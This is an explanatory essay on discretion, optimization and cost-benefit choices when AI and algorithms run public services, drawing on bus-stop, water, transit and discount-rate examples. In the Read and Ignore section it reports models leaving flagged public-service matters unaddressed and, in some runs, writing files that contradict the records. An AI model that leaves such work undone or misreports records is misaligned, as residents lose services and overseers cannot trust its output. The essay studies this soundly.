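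Discretion can also become harder to see. Swiss employment offices gave caseworkers a score for how employable each client was, and the scores nudged them towards the easier clients, a habit that Lipsky had described decades earlier. Some legal professionals who disliked algorithmic oversight resisted it by obscuring their data and stalling. Goldsmith and Yang are still fairly hopeful that AI could give officials more freedom while making them more accountable, because it leaves a record that managers can check. They support this with a diagram rather than measurements, and most of their cases come from welfare, policing and the courts. In a water department, the record would show which leak alerts an inspector had dismissed, but not the leaks that fell below the alert threshold.

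### Which tasks suit a machine?

In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, Young, Bullock and Lecy treat discretion as carrying out tasks that require "nontrivial decisions", and call it artificial discretion when an AI system carries them out. This lets them compare a machine with an official task by task, without first deciding whether a machine can exercise judgement.

Their comparison depends on how precisely someone can specify a task and how complicated its surroundings are. The case for using a machine is strongest where the task is specific and the surroundings are simple. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) adds that clear documentation, a consistent structure and frequent repetition are practical signs that a task suits automation.

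Finding leaks in customers' pipes scores well on all of these. A smart water meter reports the flow every hour, and a flow that never stops overnight usually means a leak. The program only has to compare each reading with a threshold and send a notice. Suppose a threshold of 5 litres an hour produces 2,000 notices a year, of which 600 are real leaks, while a threshold of 20 litres produces 300 notices, of which 250 are real. The lower threshold finds 350 more leaks but also sends 1,350 more false alarms, almost four for each extra leak. Whoever sets the threshold decides whether that is worth it. After that, the program needs no judgement, and it can check every meter in the city each night, which no team of clerks could do.

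It is much harder to write rules for removing bus stops. Suppose a council wants faster buses and tells its transit agency to remove stops that are too close together "without undue hardship to riders". One stop is 200 metres from the next and serves only thirty people a day, but twelve of them are going to a dialysis clinic. A designer could write a rule that protects any stop near a clinic, but another stop might be at the top of a steep hill, and another beside a school that is due to close. The designer would have to foresee each exception and write a rule for it.

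Young and colleagues expect artificial discretion to increase scale, cut costs and improve quality, but they also see serious problems of equity, manageability and political feasibility. Automating the leak notices would probably bring most of the gains with few of the problems. Software could also usefully measure the distances between bus stops and count the riders, but if the agency lets it make the list, whoever defined hardship will have decided who walks further.

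### Consistency and indifference

Automation does make it easier to treat like cases alike. Bovens and Zouridis write that under the old Dutch student grants system, two students in the same situation could get different results. They describe incidents but give no rates, so it isn't clear how often this happened. They also cite research in comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the system gave only partial support, because civil servants relied on it too heavily. A city that keeps a human involved purely as a safeguard may therefore get worse decisions than it expects.

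This consistency is an advantage for impartiality, but it has a drawback. In *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, Vredenburgh (2023) argues that AI in government is often best compared to a street-level bureaucrat, or front-line official. Many moral discussions instead treat it as a neutral source of information or a policymaker. In her view, the system often has the moral disposition of an indifferent bureaucrat, who processes the case without concern for the person. An agency that replaces many officials with such a system may also end up with a single moral outlook.

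A water department might have twenty clerks who handle requests for more time to pay a bill. Some are strict, some are lenient, and a few will call the hospital to confirm that a customer was there when the bill came. A customer refused by a strict clerk can try again and may reach a more lenient one. This is unfair to customers who don't try again, and an impartial department would want to end it. But the variety among clerks also limits the harm that any one clerk's outlook can do. If one of the twenty misreads the rule protecting homes with dialysis machines, about one in twenty of those homes is at risk of losing its water, whereas a single automated system that misreads the rule puts all of them at risk.

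A single system is also easier to correct when someone notices the mistake. An engineer can fix the dialysis rule once for the whole city, whereas a manager has to find the one clerk who has it wrong. Indifference is harder to notice because the system has followed its rules, as with the Dutch driver who owed the full fine even though the sign was missing. Bovens and Zouridis call this digital rigidity and suggest hardship clauses, which let citizens raise circumstances the program doesn't account for. These clauses give discretion back to a human official, so the city has to accept some inconsistency again.

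McCann, a legal scholar, rejects the idea that the algorithm itself exercises discretion. In McCann's view, the danger is that automation prevents people from exercising the discretion that the legislature and the public expect of them, and the remedy is to preserve that discretion in the system around the algorithm. This seems right for fixed code. The leak program makes no choice when it compares 6 litres with 5, and a person who wants to dispute the threshold can find out who set it.

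### When the machine interprets the instruction

Earlier automation moved discretion from officials to designers, but a language model returns some of it to the point where officials used to decide individual cases. Fixed code can't apply a term like "undue hardship" until a designer replaces it with something a computer can test, such as a maximum walk of 400 metres to a bus stop. With a language model, the agency can leave the words as they are. The model in effect chooses a meaning when it applies them to the details of each stop, and there may be no line of code in which an auditor could find that choice. People still shape the result by training the model and writing its instructions.

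Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026), in *DRIP-R*, tested what models do with such wording. They used Amazon's returns policy, which accepts items in "unused condition" without settling what counts as unused. They used the policy's ambiguities to write 40 return requests, each with more than one defensible outcome, and paired each request with ten simulated customers. Four models handled all 400 conversations as customer-service agents and ended each one in one of seven ways, such as a full refund, a refusal or a referral to a human.

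All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2 per cent of the scenarios, and each reached a different one in 13.3 per cent. The researchers also ran a sample of scenarios three times, and pairs of runs by the same model reached the same outcome between 28.6 and 69.5 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The conversations could differ from run to run, and the researchers had set the models to vary their responses.

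Borkakoty and colleagues conclude that each model has its own way of reading the policy. They may be right, but these figures alone do not establish it, because four models are much less likely to all agree than two runs are. If every model picked at random among the same three outcomes, any two runs would match a third of the time, while all four models would match in one scenario out of 27, or 3.7 per cent. It is safer to conclude that the outcome of an ambiguous case depended heavily on the model and the run.

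People might do no better. Two human annotators judged which outcomes were plausible for ten of the requests and disagreed about as strongly as the models did, though nobody tested trained customer-service staff. The researchers chose every request for its ambiguity, so the experiment doesn't show how often models disagree over routine returns. It does weaken the assumption that a machine will at least be consistent. A transit agency that put a language model in charge of its bus stops could lose the consistency of fixed code without regaining what Vredenburgh values in a varied staff. A lenient clerk has an outlook that she can defend and her colleagues can argue with, but a model that protects a stop on Monday and removes it on Tuesday may only be varying at random.

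More extraverted and more anxious customers got slightly better results, and more agreeable customers got slightly worse ones. The correlations were tiny, at most 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but they run in the same direction as the dispatcher's habit of sending crews to the most persistent callers. The agent's assigned manner mattered more. In all four models, agents told to be direct refused more returns than agents told to be very helpful. A city employee who adjusts the tone of a permit assistant may therefore change how many permits it grants, probably without thinking of this as making policy.

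Models may also use discretion by leaving work undone. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models the files of imaginary public services, including a city's participatory budget, in which residents help decide how to spend public money. The files contained matters that needed attention, such as proposals awaiting review and groups receiving less than their share. Under open-ended instructions like "Do what you want", the models read the records in 96.9 per cent of runs, but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7 per cent. When the researchers asked for a summary of the files, the models produced something in 86 per cent of runs, though they had read the records in only half of them.

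A vaguer instruction, to look at the files and see what needed doing, helped little. The nine directly comparable models mentioned at least one outstanding matter in 59 per cent of runs and worked on one in 3.1 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested separately, worked on one in 87 per cent of its runs, but it wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35 per cent of its runs. Davis counted doing nothing as a choice when he defined discretion, and a resident whose proposal for a wheelchair ramp stays in the queue loses out whether or not anyone decided against it. The experiment probably exaggerates the inaction, though, because the models could not ask a user questions, and in about a third of the open-ended runs they said they needed an instruction. Most were also small or old by the standards of late 2026, so newer agents may well do more.

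Results varied more between models than between instructions, so whoever buys the system has real influence. One university used the test to choose an assistant for advising applicants. It picked Mistral Small, among the least productive of the ten models, because none of its files contradicted the records or contained only filler. Another buyer could reasonably have preferred a model that did more and made more mistakes. Staff who inherit the choice may find it hard to question. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study of child welfare, warns that restrictive purchasing contracts can stop workers from finding out about the model they use.

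Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that the problem could get worse if models converge on the same answers. Their term "ambiguity collapse" describes cases in which a word or phrase has several legitimate meanings and a model settles on one, bypassing the people who would ordinarily debate it. If every model took "undue hardship" to mean a long walk, councillors would see a list of stops that looked like the plain result of their instruction. They might never learn that another reading would have put the clinic's patients first. The companies that build and deploy the models would then have the power to settle the meaning. Training may also have given the models spending preferences of their own.

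Officials also settle vague terms without telling anyone, as the critics of the 1940s knew. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept this and agree that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful. But they see models as different from officials in scale, in how readily people take a fluent answer as final, and in the lack of a named author whose decision others can appeal. For a transit agency, the lack of a named author matters most. The agency could partly address it by requiring the model to list the possible readings and sending disputed stops to a named official.

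The agency could also write a clearer rule. When Borkakoty and colleagues replaced each ambiguity in the returns policy with a fixed rule, the models' average score for following the policy rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale. For the bus stops, a fixed rule might protect every stop within 150 metres of a clinic. That would leave the model less to interpret, but the agency would have to defend the 150-metre limit to patients whose stop is 160 metres from their clinic.

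## What value choices does an optimal plan contain?

A transit agency that protects every bus stop within 150 metres of a clinic has turned a vague instruction into a condition that a computer can test. An optimizer needs its whole task in that form. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, write the general problem as

maximise *f*(*x*), subject to *g*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ 0 and *h*ⱼ(*x*) = 0.

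The decision variables *x* are the things the planner can set, such as the number of buses an hour on each route. The objective function *f* might be the minutes a timetable saves passengers. The constraints *g*ᵢ are limits. For example, if *g*₁ is spending minus the budget, it must not exceed zero. The constraints *h*ⱼ are exact requirements, such as the same number of buses leaving and returning to each depot. An optimal plan has the highest *f* of all the plans that meet every constraint.

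### Choices at each stage

Laufer and colleagues find value choices at every stage of an optimization, from modelling through measurement and computing to use. The decision variables, for example, determine what the plan can change. An agency whose variables cover only routes and timetables will never learn that higher parking prices would have sped up its buses more. Agencies can also go wrong by separating decisions that belong together. In one of the paper's examples, a transit authority decides how many highway lanes to reserve for carpools and then sets the toll. The toll affects how many people drive and the reserved lanes affect how many carpool, so two answers that are optimal separately may work badly together.

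A value can enter the model as the objective or as a constraint, with different results. A city might let private companies maximise profit as long as they provide a certain level of service to low-income neighbourhoods, or it might have a public agency maximise access within a budget. Both arrangements take account of access and money. But if the required service is two buses an hour and a third would lose a little money, the company will stop at two because it has no reason to exceed the minimum, while the agency may well run the third. Making a value the only objective can also be a mistake, since, as Laufer and colleagues note, a car designed only for safety would stay parked.

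The objective may also leave out some of the people the plan affects. A timetable that needs the fewest buses may give drivers long unpaid gaps between the morning and evening peaks, and those gaps do not affect its score unless someone has included drivers' time in the objective.

Deciding how to measure travel also involves value choices. *Learning Heuristics for Transit Network Design and Improvement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an AI system that designs bus networks and counts each change of bus as five extra minutes of travel. Researchers in this field commonly use that figure, and it is a reasonable estimate of how much passengers dislike changing. But it is probably too low for someone in a wheelchair, who would choose a network with fewer changes.

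Measuring the wrong thing can do more damage. Laufer and colleagues cite a study of an algorithm that helped distribute health services to about 200 million Americans a year. Its designers trained it to predict patients' future costs rather than their needs. Because Black patients had historically received less access to care, the algorithm recommended too few of them for extra help.

Some problems are too hard to solve as written, so modellers solve an easier version. One common method, called relaxation, loosens the constraints. A planner might allow fractions of a bus, get an answer of 2.5 buses an hour for an outlying route, and then have to round it up or down. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) suggests asking whether modellers made a simplification just to keep the mathematics "nice", and what was lost by simplifying.

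Finally, people may use the word "optimal" to justify a plan they already wanted. Laufer and colleagues point out that any decision solves some optimization problem if someone limits the options and frames the objective to suit it. A mayor who wants a tram to the stadium can ask for the line that carries the most visitors on match days. Optimizing repeatedly creates another difficulty. If an agency cuts its emptiest routes every year, some riders will stop taking the buses that connected with those routes, and those buses will look like candidates for next year's cuts.

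Laufer and colleagues argue from examples and don't measure how often such choices do harm. They also don't think the choices are always bad. But somebody has to make them, and a council that receives only the finished plan can't tell what they were.

### Whose minutes count?

Suppose a transit agency can afford one of three equally priced upgrades. It serves 9,000 residents near the centre and 1,000 in outlying neighbourhoods. The engineers agree on how many minutes a day each upgrade would save.

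| | Saving per central resident | Saving per outlying resident | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 6 minutes | 0 minutes | 54,000 minutes |
| Plan B | 4 minutes | 10 minutes | 46,000 minutes |
| Plan C | 3 minutes | 8 minutes | 35,000 minutes |

Plan B saves both groups more time than plan C, so C is a dominated option, meaning that another available plan is better for at least one group and worse for none. The agency can drop C without deciding whose time matters more.

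Dropping C takes very little value judgement. The agency has to assume that saving time is good and that nothing else important separates the two plans. If B required felling a row of old trees and C did not, B would no longer dominate C. Someone who cared only about the gap between the groups could also prefer C, because its savings differ by five minutes and B's by six, but choosing C would give everyone a longer journey to narrow the gap by one minute.

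Choosing between A and B is harder. Let *w* be the welfare weight on outlying residents, which is how much a minute saved for one of them counts relative to a minute saved for a central resident. The plans then score

plan A: 9,000 × 6 + *w* × 1,000 × 0 = 54,000

plan B: 9,000 × 4 + *w* × 1,000 × 10 = 36,000 + 10,000*w*

B is optimal if *w* is greater than 1.8. One councillor might think *w* should be that high because outlying residents have longer journeys or fewer cars. Another might reply that everyone's time is worth the same and that nine tenths of the residents live near the centre. As with the water mains, better data would not settle their disagreement.

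The agency could set *w* at 1 and announce that it has treated everybody alike. This is reasonable, but it is still a choice. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that a utilitarian welfare function adds up people's welfare on the assumption that it is comparable between people. Adding up minutes also assumes that a minute benefits a night cleaner on the edge of the city as much as an office worker in the middle.

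Equality can also mean more than one thing. Suppose the journey now takes a central resident 20 minutes and an outlying resident 60.

| What the agency counts equally | Weight this puts on an outlying minute | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Each minute saved | 1 | Plan A |
| Each percentage point off a resident's journey | 1/3 | Plan A |
| Each area's average saving | 9 | Plan B |

Each of these rules is easy to publish and apply, and each can be defended as even-handed. An optimizer cannot choose among them. Wolfert (2026) argues in *Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* that an optimizer only carries out the trade-offs already in its weights and does not discover them. This is still true if the agency converts the minutes into money, because the price it puts on each group's time is then the weight.

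Wolfert also objects that, under a constant weight, the tenth minute saved counts exactly as much as the first. If ten minutes would let outlying residents catch an earlier train to work and four would make no difference to anyone, the totals above undervalue plan B. He proposes modeling how much each affected party values each outcome, putting those preferences on a common scale, and combining them. This would make the weights explicit, but somebody would still have to decide how much each party's preferences count.

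An agency can avoid setting *w* by looking only at whoever does worst. This approach is often called egalitarian, or Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls. The smallest saving is 0 minutes under plan A, 4 under B and 3 under C, so the agency would choose B. But it must still decide what doing worst means. Suppose plan D saves everyone five minutes. D is better than B if the agency maximizes the smallest saving, but B is better if it minimizes the longest remaining journey, because outlying residents would travel for 50 minutes under B and 55 under D.

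Helping the worst-off can also mean large losses for everyone else. Suppose a plan E saved outlying residents 11 minutes and central residents nothing. The longest journey would take 49 minutes, one minute less than under B. An agency that must minimize the longest journey would have to choose E over B, even though central residents would lose 36,000 minutes of savings and outlying residents would gain only 1,000.

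Researchers have found the same conflict in more realistic models. In the experiments of *Designing Equitable Transit Networks* (2022), a utilitarian objective raised the total benefit by sacrificing service on a small number of trips. A Rawlsian objective gave every region service, given some minimum budget, but lowered the average benefit. In *Fair Railway Network Design* (2024), He, Botan and colleagues use a family of welfare functions with a parameter that shifts the objective from utilitarian to egalitarian. They think people on the periphery should not feel that they lose hours of travel so that people in the capital can gain a little. A planner could use the parameter to find a compromise, but would need a reason to choose one value over another.

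### Strict ranking or guaranteed shares

Many departments sort cases into categories of need instead of adding up benefits. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) compare two ways of dividing a fixed number of places, repairs or other goods among these categories.

Under strict ranking, the department serves the neediest category completely before it moves to the next. When it reaches a category that it can't serve in full, everyone in that category has the same chance, equal to what is left of the budget divided by the size of the category. Under weighted shares, every category gets part of the budget from the start. If category *i* has *n*ᵢ members and weight *w*ᵢ, the weights add up to *W*, and the budget covers *B* cases, then each member's chance is

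*P*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ*B* / (*n*ᵢ*W*), up to a maximum of 1.

In a hypothetical city with 100 high-need streets and 300 medium-need streets, a street's chance of repair depends on the rule and the budget as follows. "Equal shares" means that each category gets half the repairs.

| | High-need street | Medium-need street |
|---|---|---|
| 120 repairs, strict ranking | 100% | 6.7% |
| 120 repairs, equal shares | 60% | 20% |
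| 60 repairs, strict ranking | 60% | 0% |
| 60 repairs, equal shares | 30% | 10% |

With equal shares, halving the budget halves every street's chance of repair, and a high-need street remains three times as likely to be repaired as a medium-need one. Under strict ranking, it is 15 times as likely with 120 repairs and 300 times as likely with 101, because only one repair is left for all the medium-need streets. With 100 or fewer, the medium-need streets get none. Moon and Guha prove that, in general, relative gaps under strict ranking can become arbitrarily large as resources run short. With weighted shares, the gaps stay almost constant until the budget is large enough to serve some category completely.

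Moon and Guha are mainly interested in groups that are not used in the ranking. Suppose the north and south of the city have 200 streets each, but 80 of the high-need streets are in the north. Under strict ranking with 120 repairs, a northern street has a 44 per cent chance of repair and a southern street 16 per cent. With 60 repairs, the chances are 24 and 6 per cent. The gap has narrowed from 28 percentage points to 18, so the council may think the cuts have made the city more equal. Southerners may disagree, because northern streets were 2.75 times as likely to be repaired before the cuts and are now four times as likely. With equal shares, northern streets would be 1.5 times as likely to be repaired under both budgets.

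In an illustration based on a large North American city's shelter population, Moon and Guha rank families ahead of single adults for permanent housing. If there is housing for only 5 per cent of people, refugees have a 5.5 per cent chance of getting it and others have a 4.4 per cent chance, because a larger share of refugees are in families. The difference is about one percentage point, or roughly 26 per cent in relative terms. Weights of 70 for families and 30 for single adults reduce the relative difference to 13 per cent. Moon and Guha suggest that officials may look at the small absolute gap, while people waiting for housing compare their chances with those of others.

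A large relative gap does not prove that a ranking is unfair. With 60 repairs, equal shares would repair 30 medium-need streets and leave 70 high-need ones unrepaired. If "high need" means the road may collapse, a council has good reason to rank strictly by need. Moon and Guha accept that some needs are too acute for a lottery, and say they want to clarify the trade-offs of prioritizing rather than discredit it.

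Equal shares for each category also give streets unequal chances of repair, because the medium-need category has three times as many streets as the high-need category but gets the same number of repairs. If the city shared 60 repairs in proportion to the number of streets, every street would have a 15 per cent chance. With 240 repairs, equal shares would give the high-need category 120 repairs for only 100 streets, leaving 20 over. Moon and Guha's simple model leaves these unused, but a real department would need another rule for using them. All of these rules can be impartial, so the council cannot choose among them on impartiality alone.

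### When nobody can compute the best plan

Even after a council has settled the objective and every weight, the planner may be unable to find the best plan. *Fair and Efficient Investment in Public Transportation* (Bullinger, Elkind and Köck, 2026) studies a simple version of the planner's problem. Links join places, and each traveller takes the quickest route between two places. The planner can speed up a limited number of links, all by the same factor, for example by adding an express bus. The aim is to minimise either everyone's total travel time or the longest single journey.

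A computer can find the best investment quickly for one traveller. For any fixed number of travellers, there is a method whose running time grows as a power of the size of the network, but that power rises steeply as travellers are added. With three travellers, the bound on running time includes the ninth power of the number of places.

Bullinger and colleagues show that a planner can do very badly by taking the natural shortcut of picking the single link that helps most, then the next, until the money runs out. In one version of their example, eleven commuters each have a direct route of eleven links that take about a minute each. All of them could instead use a shared road, which also has eleven one-minute links but takes a minute to reach and a minute to leave. The planner can halve the time on ten links.

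Upgrading one link of the shared road cuts that route from 13 minutes to 12.5, which is still slower than going direct, so it helps nobody. The shortcut therefore upgrades one link on each of ten direct routes. Ten commuters save half a minute and the eleventh saves nothing. Putting all ten upgrades into the shared road would have cut everyone's journey to eight minutes, saving them three minutes each. A method that looks only one step ahead never finds this plan, because the shared road isn't worth using until it has had five upgrades.

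A cleverer method would solve this example, but every method has limits. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm always solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that are tractable in this sense. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. Bullinger and colleagues prove that, with any number of travellers, deciding whether some investment meets a given travel-time target is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would therefore yield one for every problem in NP. If P and NP are different, which nobody has proved, no such algorithm exists.

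Finding a nearly optimal plan can be as hard as finding an optimal one. Suppose an upgrade cuts the travel time on a link to zero. In some networks, an optimal plan would then cut everyone's travel time to zero. An algorithm guaranteed to come within a fixed multiple of the best result, even a thousand times, would have to find an optimal plan in these cases, because any multiple of zero is zero. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any such multiple.

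More realistic upgrades reduce the time on a link to a fraction *α* of what it was. For these, Bullinger and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a longest journey less than (*α* + 1)/(2*α*) times the best possible, again unless P equals NP. If upgrades halve the time on a link, that figure is 1.5. Doing nothing guarantees a factor of 2, since upgrading every link could at most halve each journey. It is still unknown whether a similar limit applies to total travel time for these upgrades.

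These results concern the hardest cases in a model where every upgrade costs the same, and a real city's network may be much easier. Even so, a planner may have to use an approximate method without knowing how far its answer is from the best, and different methods may benefit different people. An agency can partly address this by running several methods and keeping the plan that scores highest on the council's objective, since travel times under a finished plan are easy to calculate even though finding the best plan may be intractable. If two plans score almost the same but help different districts, the objective gives little reason to prefer either. The agency should then show both to the council rather than let the choice depend on the order in which the software searched.

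### The value of discarding bad plans

A defender of technical planning can accept all of this and still say that much of the work is finding plans like B and ruling out plans like C. Anyone can do that with three options, but a bus network has more possible designs than people could ever compare.

The AI bus planner that counts each change of bus as five minutes shows how useful a search can be. Its designers tested it on invented cities, some with the dimensions of real ones, at eleven different weights between passengers' travel time and the operator's costs. They compared it with a simpler method that drew up 100 networks and kept the best. On the three largest cities, for every network from the simpler method, the planner had found one at some weight with both shorter trips and less total route time to operate.

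The search still left choices for people to make. For the largest city, a variant that aimed only to save passengers time produced networks with an average trip of 27.6 minutes. An earlier method had reached 28.2 minutes with about 40 per cent less route time. An agency would have to decide whether saving 37 seconds per trip is worth the extra running costs.

In *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, Liu and Garg (2024) studied New York's parks department, which inspects street trees when residents report problems but has too few inspectors to answer every report. They used 75,076 inspection requests from 2019 to simulate thousands of ways of dividing inspections among the five boroughs and among types of problem. They scored each policy on efficiency, measured by delays and missed inspections across the city, and on equity, measured by how much the boroughs differed for the same type of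 problem. The table gives the reductions in efficiency loss and equity loss compared with the department's actual inspections.

| Policy | Reduction in efficiency loss | Reduction in equity loss |
|---|---|---|
| Most efficient | 20% | 17.5% |
| Balanced | 19% | 55% |
| Most equitable | 10% | 57% |

In simulations, all three policies beat past practice on both scores. They did so again when Liu and Garg tested them on data from 2021 and 2022, so the improvement was not specific to one year. But people chose how to calculate the scores. For example, a missed inspection counts as a delay of 100 days, and the researchers set the priority of each type of problem with the department's advice.

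A policy can beat the old one on two citywide scores and still leave some groups worse off. The most equitable policy raises Brooklyn's share of inspections from 29.5 to 34.2 per cent and cuts Queens's from 39.6 to 35.4 per cent. Costs fall substantially in most census tracts, but residents of any tract where they rise could reasonably object.

Even so, the search narrows what the city has to argue about. Moving from the most efficient policy to the balanced one raises the efficiency loss by only 1 per cent and cuts the equity loss by 46 per cent. Moving from there to the most equitable policy raises the efficiency loss by another 12 per cent and cuts the equity loss by only another 5 per cent. Councillors may disagree about whether that last step is worthwhile, but they can agree to abandon the old policy without deciding how much efficiency they would give up for equity.

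## Are the prices and forecasts in the plan neutral?

New York's parks department could compare ways of inspecting trees because it measured almost everything in days of delay. But a city choosing between a bus lane and safer pedestrian crossings has to compare hours of travel time saved with lives saved. Governments usually do this with cost-benefit analysis, which converts each effect of a project into money, adds up the benefits and subtracts the costs. An AI administrator could analyse thousands of projects this way in an afternoon, but it would need a price for each kind of effect and a forecast of how large each effect would be.

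Suppose the bus lane and the crossings cost the same. The bus lane would save passengers 250,000 hours a year, and the crossings would prevent two deaths every five years, or 0.4 a year. To compare them, the analyst needs a value of travel time and a value of a statistical life. The value of a statistical life is the total amount a group of people would pay to avoid one expected death among them. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, that value is $13.2 million. The US Department of Transportation used that figure for 2023.

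At $18 an hour, the bus lane is worth $4.5 million a year, less than the crossings, which are worth $5.3 million at $13.2 million a life. If the city values an hour at $22, the bus lane is worth $5.5 million, more than the crossings. British transport appraisals value a prevented death at roughly £2 million, which would make the crossings worth far less than the bus lane.

Economists estimate these prices from evidence, such as the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs or the tolls drivers pay for a faster road. But rich people will pay more than poor people to save an hour. Transport departments therefore commonly make a judgment about fairness that toll data can't settle, and use one average figure for everybody's leisure travel so that a lawyer's hour counts for no more than a cleaner's.

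### The discount rate

Many benefits of infrastructure arrive decades after it is paid for. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which an analyst scales down future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. At a rate *r*, a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years is worth *B*/(1 + *r*)ᵗ today. Suppose a flood barrier costs $100 million now and will prevent $300 million of damage in 50 years.

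| Discount rate | Value today of the damage prevented | Worth building? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $111 million | Yes |
| 3% | $68 million | No |
| 7% | $10 million | No |

The barrier passes at any rate below about 2.2 per cent.

One way to choose a rate is to ask how much less society should value a benefit because it comes later. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), which supplements the British government's appraisal manual, the Green Book, shows how Britain arrived at 3.5 per cent:

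*r* = *δ* + *L* + *μg* = 0.5% + 1% + (1 × 2%) = 3.5%.

Here *δ* is the preference for having things sooner, and *L* allows for unpredictable catastrophes. The growth rate of consumption per person is *g*, and *μ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If our grandchildren will be much richer than we are, an extra pound will do them less good than it does us.

The other common approach is to ask what the money would have earned if the government had left it with private investors. This usually gives a higher rate. Britain used it until 2003.

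Economists can check *g* against historical data, but *δ* is largely an ethical matter. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, concluded that governments could not use impatience to justify large, irreversible transfers of wealth from future people to present ones. The Treasury responded by asking for a second calculation, with *δ* set to zero, for any project lasting more than 50 years.

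In 2026 the Treasury published *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review of its discount rate by Freeman and Groom. They pointed out that the 2 per cent growth figure was an average for 1949 to 1999, and recommended 1.5 per cent. They also raised *μ* to 1.25 and subtracted half a percentage point for the chance of economic disaster, which gave 1.875 per cent before any allowance for a project's own risk. They called this figure "a pragmatic judgement", rounded it to 2 per cent after looking at bond yields and other evidence, and added 1 percentage point for risk.

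They also published a plausible range for each number. The lowest values together give a rate of 0 per cent, and the highest give 3.1 per cent. Adding 1 per cent for risk raises these rates to 1 and 4.1 per cent, at which the flood barrier would be worth $182 million and $40 million respectively. Few economists would defend all the lowest or all the highest values at once, and 3 per cent is a sensible choice from the middle.

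### Governments change the rate

Circular A-4 sets out how US federal agencies should analyse regulations. The 2003 version required them to show results at discount rates of both 3 per cent, based on the return on government bonds, and 7 per cent, based on the average pre-tax return on private capital. The Biden administration replaced this version in November 2023. Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the default rate went from 1.7 per cent in the draft to 2 per cent in the final text, which also recommended ways of giving more weight to benefits for poorer people. The case for a lower rate was largely factual, since by one common measure the safe return on savings had been below 3 per cent in every quarter since 2003.

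The change lasted little more than a year. In January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14192, "Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation", revoked the 2023 version and reinstated the one from 2003. *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, from EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental data, reports that the Environmental Protection Agency as a result changed the discount rate it tells staff to use in a tool for estimating the benefits of cleaner air, and removed a link to the 2 per cent guidance. A higher rate makes long-term benefits look smaller, which makes many environmental rules harder to justify.

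A companion document, Circular A-94, covers federal programmes and public investment. In April 2025 the White House budget director also revoked its 2023 version and brought back the one from 1992, which has a standard discount rate of 7 per cent. His memo, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025), gave no reasons. Federal water projects have a separate rate, which was 3.25 per cent for the year to September 2026, according to PRIA's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning* (2026).

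Britain's Treasury, by contrast, planned to cut its discount rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent to give transport, housing and social infrastructure a "fairer hearing", Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026) reported in September. The government confirmed the cut in its autumn Budget. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reports that the government accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years.

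The same barrier would fare very differently under these rules:

| Rule | Discount rate | Value today of $300 million in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| US regulations, 2003 rule (in force again) | 3% and 7% | $68 million and $10 million |
| US regulations, 2023 rule (revoked) | 2% | $111 million |
| US public investment, 1992 rule (in force again) | 7% | $10 million |
| US water projects, year to September 2026 | 3.25% | $61 million |
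| UK, before the cut | 3.5%, then 3% after year 30 | $59 million |
| UK, as Freeman and Groom recommended | 3%, then 2.5% after year 30 | $75 million |

Only the revoked American rule favours building the barrier. But Freeman and Groom proposed an exception for "social insurance" projects, which bring most of their benefits when the whole country is in trouble, such as pandemic preparedness and protection against the largest terrorist attacks. They would discount these at 1.5 per cent, falling to 1 per cent after year 30, which would make the barrier worth $157 million. A sea wall around a small resort would presumably not qualify, but one that protected a capital city might. The official who classifies the barrier could therefore determine whether the government builds it.

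New evidence and political aims both contributed to these changes. In Britain, expected growth had fallen, and ministers also wanted to build more. An AI administrator in Washington that used the official rate would have approved different projects in 2024 and 2026, while faithfully following its instructions in both years.

### Does a poor person's pound count for more?

An extra pound usually helps a poor household more than a rich one. An analyst can allow for this with a welfare weight, like the one on outlying residents' minutes in the transit example. The usual formula is

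weight = (median income / person's income)^*ε*.

The power *ε* plays the same role here as *μ* does in the discount rate. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for both, which gives someone on half the median income a weight of 2^1.25, or about 2.4.

Small changes in the power used to weight benefits by income can decide which project wins. Suppose a city can build either a drain worth $1 million to a district with half the median income or one worth $2.5 million to a district with the median income. With a power of 1.25, the poorer district's drain is worth $2.4 million after weighting and narrowly loses. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 suggested a power of 1.4, which would raise that value to $2.6 million, and the drain would narrowly win.

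Some economists would leave the weights out, which amounts to setting *ε* to zero, because governments can usually help poor people more cheaply through taxes and benefits than by moving a drain. This is a reasonable argument for a national government, but a city council often has little power over taxes and benefits.

Before the review, Britain's Treasury used two different powers: 1.3 to compare rich and poor people today, and 1 to compare people today with richer people in the future. Freeman and Groom also found that departments applied the income weights inconsistently, and recommended using them routinely.

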